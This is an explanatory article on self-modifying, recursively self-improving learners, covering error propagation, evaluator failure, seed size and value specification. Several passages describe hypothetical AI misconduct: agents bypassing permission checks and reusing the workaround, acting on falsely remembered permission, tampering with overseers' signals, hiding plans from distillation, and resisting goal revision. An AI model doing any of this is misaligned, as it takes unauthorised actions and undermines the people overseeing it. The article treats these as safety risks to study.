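# Starting simple and error propagation in recursively self-improving learning systems

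## What is a self-modifying learner, and where can errors enter?

A self-modifying learning system is a computer program that changes the code, weights or data that its later learning depends on. Its designers supply the first version, called the seed, and each version then builds its successor. A generation is one version of the system, from its adoption to its replacement, and the generations that descend from one seed form a lineage. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when the changes also make the system better at producing further changes.

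The idea is nearly as old as computing. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky later called a program built to start this process a "seed AI". Anyone who builds one has to decide how much to put into the seed and account for faulty versions helping to build their successors.

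### The loop

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of self-improvement as three operations: the system generates a candidate, obtains feedback on it, and decides what to retain. Merging feedback and decision into a single evaluator gives a shorter form. Let $S_0$ be the seed and $S_t$ the system after $t$ rounds. Then

$$C_t = P_t(S_t, X_t)$$

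$$S_{t+1} = C_t \ \text{ if } E_t \text{ accepts } C_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

$P_t$ is the rule that proposes changes, $X_t$ is the experience available to the system, and $C_t$ is the candidate. $E_t$ is the evaluator, which may be a proof checker, a test, a judge model or a person. A rejected candidate leaves the current generation in place, so a lineage can have many more rounds than generations. $P$ and $E$ have subscripts because the proposer and the evaluator may be part of the system and change with it. If people write both and neither ever changes, the subscripts are unnecessary.

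A toy program makes this concrete. Suppose a bakery wants a forecast of how many loaves it will sell each day. The program keeps one number, the forecast $w$. Each evening it looks at the day's sales $x$ and applies the rule

$$w \leftarrow w + s\,(x - w),$$

with $s = 1/4$ in the seed, so that the forecast moves a quarter of the way towards what happened. The proposer is a single line: double $s$. The evaluator replays a stored log of four days on which sales had jumped from 100 loaves to 140 and stayed there. It starts the forecast at 100, averages the misses, and accepts a candidate if the average falls.

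In round one, the seed misses by 40, 30, 22.5 and 16.9 loaves, an average of 27.3. The candidate with $s = 1/2$ misses by 40, 20, 10 and 5, an average of 18.8, so the evaluator accepts it. In round two, the proposer doubles $s$ again, to 1. The forecast then copies the previous day's sales and misses by 40, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 10, so the evaluator accepts this candidate too. Another doubling would make the forecast alternate between 100 and 180 and miss by 40 every day, so the evaluator would reject it and the lineage would keep $s = 1$.

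Suppose that sales in an ordinary week alternate between 130 and 150 loaves. Once the forecasts settle down, the seed misses by 11.4 loaves a day, its successor by 13.3, and the generation after that by 20. Both accepted changes made the bakery's forecasts worse, even though the program's own record shows its error falling by nearly two thirds.

### Learning, self-modification and recursion

The bakery program learns every evening, when it updates $w$. Ordinary machine learning works this way, using a fixed rule to turn data into better predictions. Doubling $s$ is self-modification because it changes how the program learns from then on. The program could also make a higher-level change by rewriting the line "double $s$", for instance as "try several values and propose the best".

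Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) name these layers in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They call the learned behaviour, here $w$, the policy. The inductive bias, here $s$, is whatever leads a learner to prefer one conclusion over another that fits the data equally well. A "bias update function", which in the bakery is the doubling line, revises the bias. Meta-learning, which tunes how a learner learns, and automated machine learning, which searches over algorithms and settings, both revise the bias using a search rule that people have fixed. Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that also revises the update function and then uses the revised one in later rounds.

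An older and much-used division goes by results. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels:

- Self-modification changes how the code looks without improving anything. Computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection are his typical case.
- Self-improvement tunes a system against some well-understood measure, with returns that soon diminish. Genetic algorithms belong here, and so does learning to learn.
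- Recursive self-improvement can replace the original algorithm altogether, several times over, and each version must be better than the original at optimising future versions.

Yampolskiy's terms conflict with common usage. A "self-modifying learner" usually means a program that changes how it learns, for better or worse. Most such programs would fall on his middle level, along with plain learning under a fixed rule and the doubling of $s$.

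Running a program on its own code does not make it reach the top level either. Yampolskiy's example is an optimiser that speeds up other programs and then receives its own source code as input. It might gain 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes it can no longer speed itself up.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a system has reached the top level. Bigger gains in later rounds are not good evidence, because the later proposer may have started from a state that was easier to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with two states of a system, A and B, which both score zero on the benchmark. Any proposer gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the old proposer worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would appear better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this error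 by running both proposers from identical starting points on the same budget and comparing what they produce. In one such test, on a system named MetaRSI, the revised proposer added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

### Four places for an error

An error can occur in the program that does the work, in the system's model of the world, in its goal, or in its evaluator. The loop on its own can detect an error only if the error lowers a score that the evaluator computes. How often that happens varies greatly among the four places.

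Errors in the object-level program, the part that does the actual task, are the easiest to catch. For example, the evaluator rejects $s = 2$ because the forecasts visibly swing. But a bug that doesn't affect the score passes. Suppose the bakery's code fails on any day with more than 999 sales. The log contains no such day and the proposer changes only $s$, so every generation inherits the bug. Yampolskiy argues that such harmless-looking faults may accumulate over generations until together they cause malfunction, a breakdown, or mistakes in judging later versions. Mistakes in judging matter most for a lineage, because a coding error then becomes a fault in the evaluator. He draws an analogy with the accumulation of mutations in living things but does not measure the effect.

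A faulty model of the world is a wrong belief about how things are. The bakery program treats all days alike, so after a public holiday with no sales it expects a slump. The loop can detect this error if the evaluator's data include holidays, but the four-day log has none. More generally, a system can correct a wrong belief only where it still collects evidence against it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that a system which picks its own tasks may keep choosing those on which its present strategy succeeds, leaving its weaknesses untested. They also cite work on agents that falsely remember receiving permission, which can lead them to take unauthorised actions. The agent's own tests may not flag such an action as a failure.

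The loop cannot correct a wrong goal. Suppose an unsold loaf costs the baker far more than a missed sale, but the designers told the program to keep the average forecast error small, treating forecasts that are too high and too low alike. This is misspecification, a gap between what the designers intended and what the seed's goal, assumptions or evaluator express. Each later generation may forecast better by that measure and waste more bread. No test derived from the stated goal can expose the fault, because the program is meeting that goal, so someone who knows what the baker wanted has to step in. Researchers mostly leave this problem aside. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classify 1,250 papers by what a system improves and by who validates the result, and they concede that both axes take the objective as given.

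The last place errors can enter is the evaluator. Even if the bakery's goal were right, its log would still mislead, because a forecast that copies the previous day scores well over four calm days. The loop cannot detect this itself because it has no way to check its own evaluator. Yampolskiy credits Hugo de Garis with the general point that no higher module evaluates the structures at the top of a self-improving system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe two experiments in which the evaluator failed. In one, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured on hidden answers, stayed flat. In the other, a robot's revised skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

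An evaluator with no bias at all can mislead too, if its scores are noisy. Suppose the proposer puts forward $N$ candidates, none of them better or worse than the seed, and the evaluator accepts any whose score beats the current one. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow the same distribution, the $i$-th score in the sequence is the highest so far with probability $1/i$. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

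$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1},$$

which comes to 2.9 for 25 candidates and 6.5 for 1,000. With 99 candidates and normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that the recorded score rises by about $2.5\sigma$ on average. The real gain is zero. They offer this as a reference point and not as a bound, since candidates tested on the same tasks tend to share their errors. If all the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing.

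An outside check helps to the extent that its errors differ from the evaluator's. In the same paper, $\lambda$ stands for how strongly the outside grader shares the evaluator's bias. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the outside grader is the same judge used in the same way. If the lineage has drifted toward pleasing the evaluator by an amount $b$, the outside check overstates the true gain by $\lambda b$ on average. A second judge model with the same bias toward long or confident answers would confirm much of a gain that isn't there. The problem would show up immediately in the bakery's ordinary sales records, which were never used to choose $s$.

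### Persistence and amplification

Some errors are present in the seed and others enter with a later change. The misleading log was there from the start, and it led the system to adopt the setting $s = 1$ in round two. Engineers can undo a later error by going back to the generation before it, if they kept a copy, though they lose any good changes made afterwards. They can't undo an error in the seed this way, because no earlier generation is free of it.

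Error propagation occurs when an error passes from one generation to later ones. Let $e_t$ be the size of the error in $S_t$, according to a fixed measure outside the loop. The measure must be fixed because a system that rewrites its own evaluator can show rising scores just by changing the scale. The error persists if $e_t$ stays above zero as $t$ grows, and it is amplified if $e_t$ also rises. An error may also shrink.

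In the bakery, the evaluator's fault stays the same size, the same four days in every round, while the error it causes in ordinary weeks grows from 11.4 loaves to 20 and then stops growing. Replacing the log with a good one would remove the fault, but the forecasts would still miss by 20 loaves a day. The proposer can only double $s$, which would make the error larger, so the improved evaluator would reject every candidate.

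Gong and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with two hypothetical coding agents that both find a way to bypass a permission check. One uses the workaround and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the finished task, and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may also learn the shortcut. Storage alone makes the fault persist, but repeated selection and reuse are needed to amplify it. A fixed evaluator that doesn't check permissions is enough for that amplification to occur. If the system also revises the evaluator based on outputs it has already accepted, the evaluator's blind spot may grow.

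Evidence for either claim is easy to misread. A longer run will produce more incidents because there are more chances for them to occur, so Gong and colleagues ask for rates as well as counts. To show persistence, an experimenter must remove the source of the error and make sure the system does not meet it again. The same failure in several descendants may come from a common cause rather than inheritance.

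### How far current systems fit the definition

Language-model agents now run loops like this. An agent consists of a model and the software around it. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing methods revise the model's weights, the instructions and context it receives, its stored memories, its skills, and the surrounding code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, edits a coding agent's program and archives the versions it has tested. These systems count as self-modifying because such changes last beyond the task at hand.

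Recursion is much rarer. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator and a person usually audits the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a robotics review, grades claims by their evidence. It ranks a verified gain in the improver above the mere inheritance of a revised procedure, and few studies would earn the higher grade.

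Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 52 of them, the improvement loop changes part of the system that runs the loop. In the others, it changes a component that the system uses afterwards or improves a separate target. Twenty-six studies claim to have produced a better improver, but only four of those ran a swap test from identical starting points on a matched budget. The totals are approximate because an AI assistant proposed most of the classifications, and people who checked a random sample found about a fifth of its codes wrong. An independent coder did review all the comparisons of improvers.

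Most of the 90 are in domains such as programming, where running the result or comparing it with known answers can show whether it is right. In 34, however, at least part of the signal guiding the loop comes from the system's own judgement or a judge model. Fourteen let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of these report no fixed outside reference to constrain those changes.

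## Why begin with a simple learner?

The oldest argument for beginning with a simple learner is that it takes less labour than writing a complete program by hand. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need at most about $10^9$ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation, the test he called the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work ($60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$).

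Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could write only the first part and leave the rest to teaching. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

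Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can usually think of a change to fix it. A simple starting program suits this method because each failed attempt wastes little programming.

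Turing left open how simple the machine should be. Programmers might make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. His example of the built-in system also shows how a taught error could spread. The machine holds "Everything that teacher says is true" as an established fact, so when the teacher tells it to do its homework, it infers that it should and starts work. By the same rule, it would accept any mistake the teacher made as an established fact and draw further conclusions from it.

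Turing tried to teach a child machine in the 1940s. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes it as a machine with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing was disappointed that the machine learned so slowly and needed so much teaching. His 1950 paper contains a likely reason. If rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. If each signal carries one bit and the teacher gives one signal per second, conveying $10^9$ bits would take almost 32 years without a break. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

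John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the blank notebook was a poor model of a child. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (2007) argued that evolution has given babies useful prejudices about the world, such as expecting solid objects to continue to exist when out of sight. In one experiment he cites, two-month-old babies saw an object go behind a screen and a second object come out, timed as if the first had struck it. After the experimenters removed the screen, these babies looked longer when the first object stopped short and the second moved anyway than when the two collided. Babies who hadn't seen the earlier scene looked equally long at both versions. McCarthy bet that a blank learner would need a long time just to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and he wanted a robot child to start with such knowledge.

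If he was right, a child's mind may not be easy to program. The human genome holds about six billion bits, six times Turing's figure for adult conversation, though only part of it concerns the brain. A simpler seed might still learn what evolution built into babies, but it would need more data and time. It might fail altogether if John von Neumann was right to suspect that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves.

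### The checking argument

Another reason to start small is that people can check a short program more thoroughly than a long one, which matters most for a seed because engineers cannot roll back its faults. Suppose programmers leave one fault per 1,000 lines on average, and each line is faulty or sound independently of the others. The rate is an assumption for illustration. A seed of $n$ lines then has no faults with probability

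$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/1000}.$$

This is about 61% for 500 lines, 0.7% for 5,000 lines, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ for 50,000 lines, where 50 faults are expected.

If each code review finds 90% of the remaining faults, one review raises the 500-line seed's chance of being fault-free to 95%. The 50,000-line seed needs two reviews to reach 61% and three to reach 95%, and each review means reading a hundred times as much code. In practice, later reviews would probably find a smaller share, because the faults that survive the first review are hard to see. For much the same reason, some software builders start from a tiny program that they can check by hand.

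However, the calculation treats all faults alike, and many would hardly affect a lineage. If only one fault in 50 is serious, the long seed has one serious fault on average and a realistic chance, 37%, of having none. The short seed is still safer, with a 99% chance of having none.

The two seeds are also unlikely to have the same share of serious faults. A minimal seed consists almost entirely of its proposer and evaluator, where a fault can affect every later generation. A long seed might contain the same 500 lines plus 49,500 lines of ready-made skills. If faults in the skills cannot affect what the evaluator accepts, and the system can replace the skills later, both seeds have the same 61% chance of starting with a sound core. Designers could therefore get much of the benefit of a minimal seed by keeping the evaluator small and separate, even if the rest of the seed is large.

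Some errors do not become more likely as a program gets longer. The bakery's misspecified goal takes one line of code, and a 500-line program with no other errors can contain it just as a 50,000-line program can.

A small seed also has more left to learn. If it writes another 49,500 lines for itself at the same fault rate, it ends up with about as many faults as the long seed had, unless its evaluator catches them. In that case, starting small helps only if the evaluator was sound before the seed began to grow.

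Checking also becomes harder as the system grows. People can read a short seed line by line, but they may have to rely on tests for whatever it later becomes. Turing observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside it, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He did think a machine could unlearn what it had learned, and wrote that learned processes therefore never give completely certain results.

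### Drexler's distillation

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, K. Eric Drexler (2015) proposes using an advanced AI system to build a simple learner, one that contains as little knowledge as possible. He imagines a situation in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems rapidly, but nobody understands how they work inside or has fully solved the problem of controlling them, and commercial and other pressures ensure that people will use them anyway. MDL stands for minimum description length. A system's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program or text that specifies it.

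The starting point is an improvement operator. One AI rewrites a second AI to produce a third, which scores better on some metric:

$$\text{Improve}(\text{base AI},\ \text{object AI},\ \text{smarter}) \to \text{smarter AI}.$$

The metric can be something other than intelligence. Drexler replaces "smarter" with "smaller", on condition that the product still performs its tasks adequately. He then applies the initial AI to itself:

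$$\text{Improve}(\text{initial AI},\ \text{initial AI},\ \text{smallest that passes}) \to \text{distilled AI}.$$

The distilled AI studies a suitable curriculum before its tests, so it must be able to learn but doesn't need to know the material beforehand. The tests also cover open-ended learning and the ability to improve AI systems. The easiest way to save space is to leave out whatever the curriculum can supply. This includes vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach, and a system with no information about particular languages cannot guess whether its dictionary should be Chinese or Klingon. It also includes history, as well as facts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the electron's mass. The remaining knowledge should come mostly from formal subjects such as logic and mathematics.

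This learner is small but starts with some built-in expectations. Drexler credits infants with strong expectations about the abstract structure of language and very weak ones about its words, and he wants the machine to have a similar division. McCarthy would keep more, because his robot child starts with knowledge about solid objects, which distillation would tend to remove if the curriculum could teach it easily.

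People then teach copies of the distilled learner using material they have selected and audited, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A copy that designs aircraft could learn aerodynamics and mechanics without learning about politics. Because the learner started with almost no knowledge, its teachers have a good idea of what it knows. They must also consider what it could infer from the lessons, which Drexler concedes may be extraordinarily hard to judge when the lessons involve informal knowledge of the world.

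The last control is checkpoint and restart, which means saving a copy of the system's state and starting again from it. If every task starts from the same checkpoint, nothing the system learns on one task carries over to the next. An error that arises during a task disappears when the task ends, but an error in the checkpoint itself comes back every time. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint when development goes wrong and try a different approach.

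The scheme depends on AI becoming able to improve AI systems before it develops dangerous agency, which for Drexler roughly means forming long-range goals and acting on them effectively in the outside world. If dangerous agency comes first, he assumes that developers can go back to an early, harmless checkpoint and redevelop the improvement ability in a controlled way. Either way, the developers would be distilling a system that isn't working against them.

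He expects distillation to remove plans as well as facts, because a specific plan for acting on the outside world needs a lot of information about that world, which general learning doesn't require. He raises the objection that a hostile system might hide a plan inside structures that are useful for the task, where it would be hard to find and remove. He replies that a superintelligent distiller could build new, compact structures to do the same job, and that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded."

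The reply is convincing for clutter that has built up by accident. It is much weaker against a hostile system, because in the central step the initial AI rewrites itself. It could return a program that is short but longer than necessary, with the plan still inside. The developers might not notice, since no general procedure can find the shortest program for a job. The reply therefore assumes either that dangerous agency has not yet appeared or that a trustworthy earlier system does the rewriting.

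Pressure to be small can also fail to remove an error that makes a program shorter. The bakery program's faulty setting, $s = 1$, reduces the update rule to $w \leftarrow x$, which is shorter than the seed's rule. A distiller using the misleading four-day log as its test would select the faulty rule because it is shorter and scores better. How designers measure length also matters. Drexler suggests that a description might draw on a library of packaged algorithms and refer to each by its index number. A fault inside the library would then add nothing to the measured length, so the pressure to be small would not remove it.

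Both proposals end with a small learner that people have to teach. People write Turing's child machine and can read it, but an advanced system writes Drexler's, possibly in a form that no person can follow, so the checking argument only partly applies to it. Drexler's learner also comes late in one line of systems and starts another, and it may carry over faults that the tests didn't reveal. His proposal gives a reason to strip a system of its knowledge before teaching it again, but not to write a small program in the first place.

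Drexler finds support for the separation in existing practice. Machine-learning researchers write compact specifications and train them on gigabytes of data, which produces megabytes of opaque numbers. He argues that starting without content makes results easier to reproduce and reduces biases that depend on a system's particular history.

### Where would human values go?

Distillation removes whatever the tests don't require, which could include anything the system had learned about what people want. A minimal seed written by hand may never have contained that knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on the complexity of value suggests that this omission is serious. *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry he co-wrote for the online forum LessWrong, argues that if designers had to finish an AI without letting it learn anything more from people, its goals would have to contain a large amount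 of information.

The entry starts with a list of things that many people value for their own sake, including health, truth, beauty, friendship and freedom. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An AI that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom when that made them happier, but with enough power it could create more happiness by filling the world with brains set to be as happy as possible.

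Yudkowsky adds that no short rule generates the list and that small omissions can be disastrous. If a complete specification of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes might be the requirement that somebody is conscious to experience that life.

The support for these claims is uneven. The entry is right that most 1,000-byte strings have no much shorter description, since fewer than one in $10^{24}$ can have its own description of 990 bytes or less. But this applies to random strings, and human values come from evolution and culture, so they may contain patterns that a random string lacks. The 950-byte example is an illustration, not a measurement. Better evidence comes from attempts to reduce all values to one principle, such as pleasure, which keep leaving out things people care about.

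LessWrong's entry contrasts this with factual knowledge, much of which can be learned by preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If the contrast holds, a small seed could contain a general method for correcting its beliefs but nothing comparable for correcting its goals. Later generations would tend to have fewer false beliefs as evidence came in, but they would still lack any value missing from the seed.

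One reply is that people can teach values later. The thesis is about an AI that has to be complete when its designers finish it, and a child machine is not meant to be. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) himself recommends detailed learning from human values, so a seed might need only a method for learning them. Arbital's 2017 article *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* separates the length of a description of the values from the length of the shortest program that could learn them, and finds no strong reason to think that the program must be long.

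But according to the article, nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory program of this kind, even in principle. One obstacle is that the system may tamper with the signals people use to direct it. Suppose a person's signal determines which of two goals the system pursues, and the system can score 10 on the first but only 4 on the second. If it simply maximises its score, it gains by forcing the signal to select the first goal, whatever the person wanted. People also make mistakes, especially about complicated questions, and may notice a failure too late to correct it.

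Teaching values later also conflicts with a common requirement for seeds. The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry *Seed AI* holds that a self-rewriting system must keep its original goals as it changes. A system that protected its first goals would resist lessons that altered them. The seed would have to treat its early goals as provisional and let people revise them, and its designers would have to get that disposition right from the start.

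Another reply is to leave the values outside the learner. In Drexler's scheme, a specialist that proves theorems doesn't need to know what makes a good life, because people choose its tasks and decide what to do with its answers. The essay *Value is complex and fragile* challenges this approach, claiming that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human value system". It describes a hypothetical device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a building asks it to maximise her distance from the building's centre, and the device could do this by detonating a nuclear weapon.

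That device is dangerous because it can take any route to the outcome. A theorem prover that can only return a proof has far fewer routes, so it can be useful without a full account of human values. There is no clear line between the two, though. Drexler acknowledges that tasks from circuit design to strategic planning use the same kind of reasoning about means and ends, and that people could combine narrow specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. Even limited tasks can be hard to specify. Arbital's example is making a single strawberry using molecular nanotechnology and then stopping, with as few side effects as possible. According to the article, no simple rule was known that would reliably identify a task like that from what people tell a system.

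The values take just as much information to specify whether they are taught to the learner or kept outside it. Teaching moves that information into the curriculum, while keeping the values outside leaves it with the people who choose the tasks and judge the results. Those people have to supply the information, and their mistakes come with it. If the lineage can also rewrite its evaluator, values stored there are as exposed to later changes as values written into the seed.

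## Is there a size below which self-improvement fails?

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann tried to explain why machines make things simpler than themselves while living things do not. A lathe is more complicated than anything it makes, but animals have offspring as complicated as they are, and evolution has produced more complicated ones over time. He suspected that size explained the difference. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, describes a minimum number of parts below which "complication is degenerative", meaning that a machine can build only simpler machines. Above this complexity threshold, a machine can build others that are equally or more complex, and the growth can become "explosive". If the same holds for learners, a seed with no faults could still be too small to start a lineage that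 improves.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann found a way for a machine to build its equal without containing a plan of itself that includes a plan of the plan, and so on forever. He imagined machines floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, which they could join together. His self-reproducing machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes; a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two. The machine's own tape describes these three units but not the tape itself.

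To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring can then reproduce in the same way. The machine avoids a regress by using the tape once as instructions and once as an object to copy.

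The design also separates errors that descendants inherit from errors that they don't. Suppose the machine has a fourth unit that does useful work and is also described on the tape. If the constructor builds this unit badly from a correct tape, the offspring is faulty but can still produce sound offspring, whereas an error on the tape passes to later generations. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that a random change to the description of the fourth unit can give later generations a new ability, while damage to the description of the other three leaves the machine unable to reproduce. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann chose a constructor that could build anything because he wanted machines that also did useful work, which could become more complex as the machines evolved.

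Von Neumann described "complication" as "the potentiality to do things", so a machine is complicated if it can do difficult things, however many parts it has. He gave no unit for complication and never precisely defined either it or the threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the description length of the shortest self-reproducing machine could serve as a modern measure of the threshold.

That length depends heavily on what the surroundings provide. In the programming language Python, 31 characters are enough:

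`c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)`

This program prints its own text. The part in quotation marks serves as the tape, and the last instruction uses it both as a template and as the text to insert. But the program needs a Python interpreter, which is many thousands of times longer. Learning systems raise the same problem of what to count toward their size. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a program that improves other programs by calling a language model, which is far larger than the program. The software developer Matt Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, guessed that the minimum might be the description length of the hardware or programming language plus a model of the environment, whose length he did not know.

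Reproduction is also much easier than improvement. The Python program can print perfect copies of itself forever, and none will be better than the first.

### Introspection in place of size

Zhang and colleagues propose that a seed needs introspection more than size. They mean the ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change, and they make no claim about consciousness. Their starting point is a result that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, known as the second recursion theorem. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. Then there is a program $e$ such that

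$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes. In other words, $e$ behaves exactly as if $f$ had already transformed it. If $f$ turns any text $x$ into a program that prints $x$, then $e$ prints its own text, like the Python example.

Other choices of $f$ give more useful programs. Zhang and colleagues combine a simulator $f_T$, which runs a program for at most $T$ steps so the simulation always finishes; an evaluator $V$, which scores the run; and a modifier $M$, which rewrites the program based on the score. Applying Kleene's theorem to $M \circ V \circ f_T$ yields a program that simulates itself, scores the run and outputs a changed version of itself, which can then do the same.

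Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about systems that can make any prescribed edit to any part of their own code. Such a system must contain a description of itself and the machinery to read it, as von Neumann's machine does, if it computes every edit itself and nothing outside it supplies its code. The second condition is restrictive, because ordinary software can read its own source file from a disk. Zhang and colleagues regard software that does this as dependent on its surroundings. But the disk neither evaluates nor improves the code, so a program could lack the inner description and still do all the work of improving itself.

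Another theorem by Zhang and colleagues, that a program of their kind can reach any source code in a finite number of self-modifications, is too strong if taken literally. By their definition, each step applies the modifier and evaluator stored in the current program, so a given seed has only one possible future. A seed whose modifier returns every text unchanged will never change. Their proof uses a particular modifier, which tries all texts in order of length, and an evaluator that accepts everything. It does show that for every part of such a program, some possible modifier can change it. Putting a safety rule in the program's own code therefore doesn't permanently protect the rule, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee would have to be enforced from outside.

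Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no evaluation procedure can tell for every program whether it meets a given standard of performance. A practical evaluator can instead judge what a program does within $T$ steps, or accept only changes it can verify, as the Gödel machine does by requiring a proof.

None of these theorems establishes a threshold in performance, but Zhang and colleagues conjecture that below some level of self-modelling, errors accumulate and progress stalls, while at or above it each round brings a real gain. They think current language models are probably below that level, partly because there is no established evidence that deployed models can read and change their own weights.

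The evidence Zhang and colleagues review is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it, which suggests some inside knowledge. Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in 21 models. Several self-correction methods level off after a few rounds, but a poor evaluator could cause that even in a system with an excellent model of itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy from training on earlier models' output, could also stall such a system. They leave open whether the threshold would be sharp or gradual.

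### Mahoney's bound

Mahoney considered how much a program could add to itself without help. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulated world in which agents improve themselves without outside selection or outside information on how to do so. He found none and wrote his own. As Yampolskiy describes Mahoney's definitions, a goal assigns a number to each output, and a program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a successor that does better by that goal, the successor outputs a better one still, and so on without end.

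Mahoney's bound applies to a program that is closed, meaning that it receives no input after it starts, and deterministic, meaning that it uses no random numbers. Let $K(x)$ be the description length of $x$, and let $S_n$ be the program after $n$ rewrites. Anyone who has the seed can recover $S_n$ by following one instruction: replace the program with its own output $n$ times, then print the result. The seed, the number $n$ and that instruction therefore specify $S_n$ completely, which gives

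$$K(S_n) \le K(S_0) + \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + c.$$

Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. The next term is the number of bits needed to mark where the number ends, and $c$ is the fixed length of the instruction. After a million rewrites, the gain is at most about 29 bits plus $c$. A program that had rewritten itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang could have gained at most about 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, plus $c$.

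The enumeration in Zhang and colleagues' proof is consistent with this. It tries texts in order of length, so it takes about $2^k$ rewrites to reach a typical text of $k$ bits. The program hasn't added those $k$ bits of information, because stopping at that particular text requires specifying the number of rewrites, which itself takes about $k$ bits.

The bound doesn't depend on a program rewriting itself. In the mailing-list thread *A model of RSI* (2008), a member named Denis objected that there is no substantial difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that only changes its data. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions self-improvement was no different from running a simple program whose output gets better with more time. He then suggested that what really distinguished self-improvement was the absence of outside information, which would exclude machine learning and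 human education. It would also exclude the bakery program, which receives new sales figures every day.

### What has to come from outside

Suppose a seed's designers could answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what they want, and nothing in the seed gives any clue to the answers. A closed lineage would need around $2^{1000}$ rewrites to add that much information, which it could do by trying every possible set of answers in turn. The right set would come up eventually, but nothing in the system would mark it as right.

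Computation can still work out what the designers' statements imply. If the baker says that an unsold loaf costs two dollars and a missed sale costs one, the program can work out, from those costs and the sales record alone, that it should bake few enough loaves for demand to exceed supply on two days out of three. But no amount of computation on the original code would reveal those two costs.

Giving the system outside data solves the problem only if the data contain the missing facts. Years of sales records could make the bakery program's description much longer without containing anything about the cost of wasted bread. Random numbers would lengthen the description even faster, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*.

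The bound therefore causes more trouble for a minimal seed than for a well-informed one. A closed minimal seed has almost no clues to what people want, whereas a system that starts with a large library of human writing has many and, with enough computation, may draw better conclusions from them.

### Why speed and skill can still grow

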